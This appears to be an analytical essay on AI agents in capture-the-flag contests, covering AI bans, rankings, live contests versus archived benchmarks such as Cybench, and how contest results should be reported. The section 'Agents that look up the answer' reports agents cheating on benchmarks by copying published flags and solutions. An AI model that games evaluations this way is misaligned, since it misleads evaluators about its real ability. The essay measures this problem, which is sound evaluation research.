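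At RITSEC, 28 of the top 50 teams appeared to use AI even though the rules forbade it, which supports the claim that AI had changed the world ranking. But RITSEC and BYUCTF removed many offenders, which partly contradicts the essay's claim that bans are almost impossible to enforce. They did so only near the top of the scoreboard, and it took a great deal of work.

People who regard agents as one more tool reply that hackers have always used whatever was available. Despite its title, *The Death of the CTF* describes a future for the contest as a test of who can best design and direct a system of agents. Some evidence suggests that direction still matters. Cauquil collected solving times for a puzzle written to be tackled with AI. People alone took three to four hours, models alone took 30 to 45 minutes, and models with human guidance took 15 to 20 minutes. These figures are rough and come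 from players' feedback, but they suggest that guidance about halved the models' time.

Ph0wn's survey also suggests that many players accept AI without being enthusiastic about it. Apvrille reports that 80 percent hold no grudge against AI, but only 20 percent chose the answer that welcomed it as a new way of solving challenges. Another 30 percent just wanted to win, and 30 percent wanted to learn, in both cases "with or without AI". The survey couldn't reach people who had already stopped playing because of AI.

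The survey gives some support to both sides of the argument about cost. Fewer than 30 percent of Ph0wn's respondents had a paid AI account, so most weren't buying an advantage. But Apvrille had the impression that nearly all teams had one at Insomni'hack, a more competitive event. *The CTF scene is dead* adds that contests aren't even a good test of skill with AI, because much of the necessary software is free to copy. Veria Labs has published its agent, for example, although teams that copy it still have to pay to run it.

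Supporters of human-only contests often point to chess. Computers have long played better than people, but tournaments survive because players can't consult them during a game. *The CTF scene is dead* uses this comparison against people who welcome agents, but the comparison also suggests that CTFs could continue where organizers can watch the players, as chess organizers do and as LakeCTF's organizers could with their finalists. Organizers of an online contest with 800 teams have no equivalent way to supervise players.

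Programming contests have banned language models too, but lina argues in a forum discussion that a ban is harder to enforce in CTFs. A programming contestant submits a program that judges can examine for signs of AI, while a CTF player submits only a flag and can invent an innocent explanation afterwards. RITSEC partly got around this by asking for explanations, but its challenges lead doesn't know whether the same methods will work in a year.

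The lead doesn't recommend RITSEC's policy for most contests, but thinks KalmarCTF's optional scoreboard could be a reasonable model. In-person contests offer stronger protection, but they can't replace open ones. LakeCTF's final had room for only ten teams, and many students who play for free at home couldn't afford to travel to one. So far, no organizer has run a large contest that is both easy to enter and easy to supervise.

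### CTFtime's ranking

CTFtime could influence organizers more than any single contest, because many teams compete in large part for its world ranking. It doesn't appear to have adopted a general policy on AI. Each organizer sets its own rules and reports its own results, and contests with opposite policies count towards the same ranking. Infobahn earned 97 points for winning RITSEC under a strict AI ban, and Veria Labs earned 50 for winning BSidesSF with its agent.

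A team's 2026 CTFtime ranking therefore combines results people achieved alone with results that depended heavily on agents. CTFtime could separate the two by asking organizers to label their contests and publishing a ranking for each kind. That would give human-only teams something to compete for, but it would also give other teams a reason to secretly use agents in human-only contests, an incentive KalmarCTF and UMassCTF had tried to avoid creating.

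## What live contests show that archived benchmarks cannot

Live contests use challenges that have no published solutions yet, and they compare an agent with people working on them at the same time. Archived benchmarks have neither advantage, and published solutions have clearly raised some of their scores. But a live result comes from one unrepeatable run on a few dozen challenges, and many of the people in the comparison now use agents too. Researchers can get the other claimed advantages of live contests, such as long runs and outside expertise, without entering one.

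### Old challenges and new ones

Lee and colleagues made the most direct comparison in the summer of 2025, when they ran the same agents on old challenges and in five live contests. Their test system, CTFusion, connects agents to contests on the CTFd platform. Each agent works in its own isolated environment and submits flags to a program that sits between the agents and the contest website. The agents share one team account, and the program forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge. It checks later flags itself and keeps a separate record for each agent, so one agent's solve doesn't close the challenge to the others.

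This keeps extra teams off the scoreboard, but the shared account still gets credit for every challenge its agents solve. In a contest with dynamic scoring, those solves also reduce the points human teams can earn from the same challenges. The system also requires organizers who accept agents, which rules out contests like RITSEC's in 2026.

The old challenges were 180 from NYU CTF Bench, which collects problems from the CSAW contests of 2017 to 2023. Each agent had three attempts at every challenge:

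| Model and harness | Solved, old challenges | Solved, live contests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, EnIGMA | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1, D-CIPHER | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, EnIGMA | 17.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, D-CIPHER | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER | 10.6% | 5.1% |

On average, the agents solved 14.4 percent of the old challenges and 6.3 percent of the live ones. Contamination may explain the gap, but the live challenges may also have been harder. Lee and colleagues used CTFtime's weights as a rough guide to difficulty and found the two sets broadly comparable, with averages of 31.6 for the old contests and 39.6 for the live ones. The live average is still higher, and the weights depend partly on players' votes. At SekaiCTF, one of the two live contests with the highest weights, five of the six agents solved nothing.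 The team calls its result suggestive, which seems right.

Memorized flags probably explain little of the gap. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave newer models only the descriptions of old reverse-engineering challenges and asked for the flags. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the exact flag for 7.4 percent of the picoCTF challenges and a partly correct one for 25.9 percent. On NYU CTF Bench, the benchmark in Lee's comparison, the models recalled almost nothing. After the researchers renamed or reworded challenges, agents still solved most of the ones they had solved before.

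A model can memorize a method without memorizing the flag, however, and renaming a familiar program might not hide it. Lee's team tried to test for this by telling agents to rely only on their own reasoning. Across two models, solves on NYU CTF Bench fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. But the instruction may also have discouraged the agents from using ordinary security knowledge, and part of the 14-solve drop could be chance.

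### Agents that look up the answer

The evidence that agents copy published answers is much stronger, because their logs show them doing it. When Lee's team gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6 to 24.1 percent. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating, 63 in which the agent copied a flag and 8 in which it followed a published solution. The prompt told the agent to begin with a web search, so these numbers don't show how often an agent would cheat without that instruction.

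CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own logs from Cybench, another archived benchmark, and found far fewer cases. GPT-5 had used online answers to solve challenges three times, and its predecessor o3 had done so once. These cases made up at least 0.3 percent of the logs. CAISI also discovered that agents had found a flag someone accidentally left in a configuration file.

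In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) conclude that agents cheat routinely and that this inflates reported scores far beyond the models' real ability. They ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges, using three prompts that differed in how strongly they warned against cheating, and audited all 1,518 runs. Earlier audits had found cheating in only 0.3 to 3.4 percent of runs. Estimates will vary this much as long as testers give agents different tools and instructions.

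Some flags are also easier to reach than the challenge's author intended. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 archived challenges. The agents recovered 1,056 flags, but only 62 to 87 percent of these, depending on the benchmark, had a working attack in the logs. Of the remaining flags, nine were confirmed cases of recall. In most of the other cases, the agent found the flag without a demonstrated attack, for example in a readable file.

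Live contests mainly prevent copying, since there is usually nothing correct to copy until the contest ends. Researchers can therefore leave web search on, as human players do. On an archived benchmark, they have to either turn it off or check the logs for copied answers. Live contests don't prevent shortcuts like the one CAI used at Dragos, where it found a flag by listing the readable text in a program, but that was a valid solution.

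Live contests offer less protection against agents finding answers online when someone leaks a flag or an agent enters late, as CAI did at Pointer Overflow. Agents at picoCTF even found fabricated flags online. A contest entry therefore needs a log of the agent's searches as much as a benchmark run does.

### Where Cybench stands

Cybench, which has been one of the main benchmarks for comparing models' hacking ability, contains 40 challenges from four contests held between 2022 and 2024. *Cybench* (2024) explains that the contests were chosen partly for the quality of their published solutions. These solutions helped confirm that the challenges worked, but later models could also train on them. The problem was smaller in 2024 because most of the models tested had training data that ended in 2023, before one of the four contests took place.

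In 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of the challenges in the Cybench benchmark, according to AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026). By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved every challenge it tried, on all ten attempts. In the model's system card, which describes its testing, Anthropic calls the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about the strongest models and questions whether to keep reporting CTF benchmarks. Anthropic had also found that its earlier grading marked some correct flags wrong.

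Contamination is unlikely to explain most of that rise, because models also improved on challenges they were much less likely to have seen. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports results on its own private set of challenges. No model could complete any of the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview solved them 73 percent of the time.

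A benchmark reveals little about differences between models that solve all or nearly all of its challenges. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* attributes some of the confusion over how Mythos Preview compared with GPT-5.5 to benchmarks on which both scored close to the maximum. Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks, but it could score only slightly higher on those benchmarks. Cybench can still distinguish between weaker models. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four models solved between 17 and 27 percent of its challenges with ten attempts at each.

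Strong models can also do badly on Cybench if the tester gives them a small budget or an unsuitable harness. Milner's team used D-CIPHER and stopped each attempt at $3. The six models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had a median recovery rate of 36 percent.

Testers don't always use the same Cybench challenges, either. Anthropic ran 37 of the 40 in October 2025 and 35 in April 2026. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares agents by cost as well as success, used a version with 39, allowed three flag submissions per challenge and averaged three runs. Two published Cybench scores may therefore differ because of the setup rather than the models.

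Old challenges also break. When Lee's team prepared the 210 challenges in NYU CTF Bench, 21 had missing files or depended on network addresses that no longer worked. The team repaired about half of them and dropped the rest. An agent that fails a broken challenge looks weaker than it is. If a challenge broke during a live contest, hundreds of teams would complain and the organizers would probably fix it.

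### Human results on the same clock

Archived benchmarks sometimes include human results. Cybench rates the difficulty of its challenges by how quickly people solved them in the original contests, and the hardest took expert teams nearly 25 hours. But these times cover only the teams that succeeded. A live scoreboard also shows how many teams failed, how the typical team did, and how people divided their limited time over a weekend among many challenges.

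How much a rank means depends on who else played. GPT-5 solved ten challenges in total across the three contests that Palisade entered in 2025, and its percentile was about the same in each, although CTFtime gave them weights of 96, 82 and 37. Reworr and colleagues point out that at ASIS, GPT-5 finished between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a team of that standing that comes 24th may have had only a few members playing that weekend.

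In 2025, the human baseline already included a growing number of competitors who used AI. Reworr's team estimated that at least a quarter of the participants at another event, the HackYeah CTF Village, did so. By the spring of 2026, the leaders at BSidesSF had automated most of their solving, and RITSEC had disqualified more than half of the world's top 50 teams for using AI. Open online contests now mainly rank combinations of people and agents against each other.

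Solving times from old contests are valuable because they date from before agents could do much of the work. Nobody can collect such data again from an anonymous online field, but organizers can still get a small human baseline by supervising players in person, as LakeCTF did in its final.

### Tuning, and whether outsiders do it better

The short deadline of a live contest, which Anthropic values, is an advantage over a fixed test, where developers can study the failures, change the harness and retry the same challenges. Some of the resulting improvement, including part of the rise in InterCode-CTF scores, may apply only to those challenges.

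Agents and people can still prepare for a live contest by studying similar challenges. Ji and colleagues gave CTFAgent notes from old write-ups, and the fast human players that Petrov and Volkov questioned relied on years of practice. New challenges are mostly new combinations of known methods. Even designs that resist models lose that protection as solutions enter the training data, according to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026). A good live result therefore shows that an agent can apply known techniques to a problem it hasn't seen, but usually not that it can invent a new kind of attack.

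Petrov and Volkov's case for letting outside teams compete rests partly on an example in which outsiders got more out of models on a fixed test, not in a live contest. Meta had reported success rates of 5 percent on one kind of memory-error test and 24 percent on a harder kind. Google's Project Zero, a security research team, raised the first to 100 percent and the second to 76 percent by changing the agent.

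Contests may also attract fewer outsiders than their organizers hope. For AI vs Humans, Palisade invited nine security startups, three groups of researchers and two leading AI companies. One research group and one AI company accepted, but no startups did. Petrov and Volkov suspect that the startups already had customers or other ways to prove their products. Alias Robotics and three individuals approached Palisade on their own. The agents that entered may therefore not have been the strongest available.

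### Long runs

The two defence contests in 2025 exposed failures that short challenges would not have revealed, such as Claude losing track of its task after many rounds of summaries. Most contest entries have been less demanding. CAI played for three hours at each of the March contests, and agents usually solve separate challenges without having to remember earlier ones.

AISI tests models on long operations without a contest. One of its simulated networks requires an attack of 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Because AISI could repeat the test, it could also measure how the model's progress depended on the amount of text it processed. Progress was still increasing at the limit of 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

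These networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Unlike them, a contest against people tests how an agent copes when its opponents notice what it is doing and change their plans. Private tests can also become too easy, as AISI's hardest network did for GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What 19 out of 20 is worth

Several agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges in AI vs Humans, or 95 percent. Suppose that those 20 were a random sample from a large pool of similar challenges. The agent's success rate on the whole pool could be quite different from 95 percent, and a confidence interval gives the range of rates that fit the result reasonably well. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses this formula:

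(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of challenges, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 0.95 and n = 20, the formula gives 0.877 ± 0.114, or roughly 76 to 99 percent. An agent that could solve only 76 percent of the pool would solve at least 19 of 20 challenges about one time in 30.

Palisade's weaker agent solved 14 of the same 20 challenges, which gives an interval of 48 to 85 percent. The two agents' intervals overlap, although comparing the agents challenge by challenge would be a better test of which was stronger. More challenges would make the intervals much narrower. An agent that solved 76 of 80 would have the same 95 percent success rate as the stronger agent, but an interval of 88 to 98 percent.

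The calculation is also too generous, because contest challenges aren't a random sample. Palisade chose two categories that agents could handle offline and set the difficulty using an older agent's results. The interval doesn't apply to the same agent's performance on web challenges or at PlaidCTF.

It also leaves out luck within a run. An agent may solve a challenge on one attempt and fail on the next. Three of AISI's ten attempts at the network attack ended in a complete takeover, so someone who saw only one attempt would have had a 30 percent chance of seeing it succeed. Live entrants are always in that position. Rerunning the agent after the contest would show how much its solves vary, but not what rank it would have reached under pressure from the same rivals. Lee's team gave no confidence intervals for its live results because it couldn't repeat the runs often enough.

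Archived benchmarks are better than live contests for showing why agents succeed or fail. Benkraouda's team kept the harness the same on 88 challenges, changed only the model or the style of prompt, and found that the model mattered most. On hard challenges, agents could usually map out a program but got stuck working out what it did, and extra money or reasoning rarely helped. Results from a live scoreboard can't be used to separate these causes because the entries differ in several ways at once.

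### What a contest report should state

Publishing only the best results can make an ordinary agent look exceptional. If an agent has a 10 percent chance of finishing in the top 5 percent of any given contest, it has a 65 percent chance of at least one such finish in ten contests (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Readers who see only that result can't tell the agent from one that finishes that high every time.

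Anthropic published all seven of its results from 2025, including the two contests in which Claude solved nothing. Alias Robotics also listed its 859th-place finish at Cyber Apocalypse, but *Cybersecurity AI* opens by claiming "Rank #1 at multiple events". Of the five contests the paper lists, CAI finished first only at NeuroGrid, where it played against other AI teams, and it held first place only temporarily at Dragos.

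To be usable as evidence, a report on a contest entry should state:

- which models the agent used, including any that took over for part of the work
- what the harness could do, with its prompts and whether it had web access
- everything people did after the start, such as giving hints, restarting the agent or choosing the next challenge
- the total cost, including failed attempts
- when the agent started and stopped, and how many copies ran at once
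- the final rank, with the numbers of both registered and active teams
- every contest the entrant tried with that agent, whatever the result.

Tang and colleagues report cost and setup almost completely, giving the model, harness and price of each configuration, but their published running time is harder to interpret. Logs would let outsiders check such figures. CAISI recommends sharing transcripts and method details for this reason, and Palisade has put its GPT-5 transcripts online.

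Some of this would be easy to arrange. An entrant could announce before a contest that its agent will play, so that others would notice if a bad result went unreported. Organizers who run the model service themselves, as HalCTF's did, could record each agent's requests and spending as they happen instead of relying on what the entrant reports.
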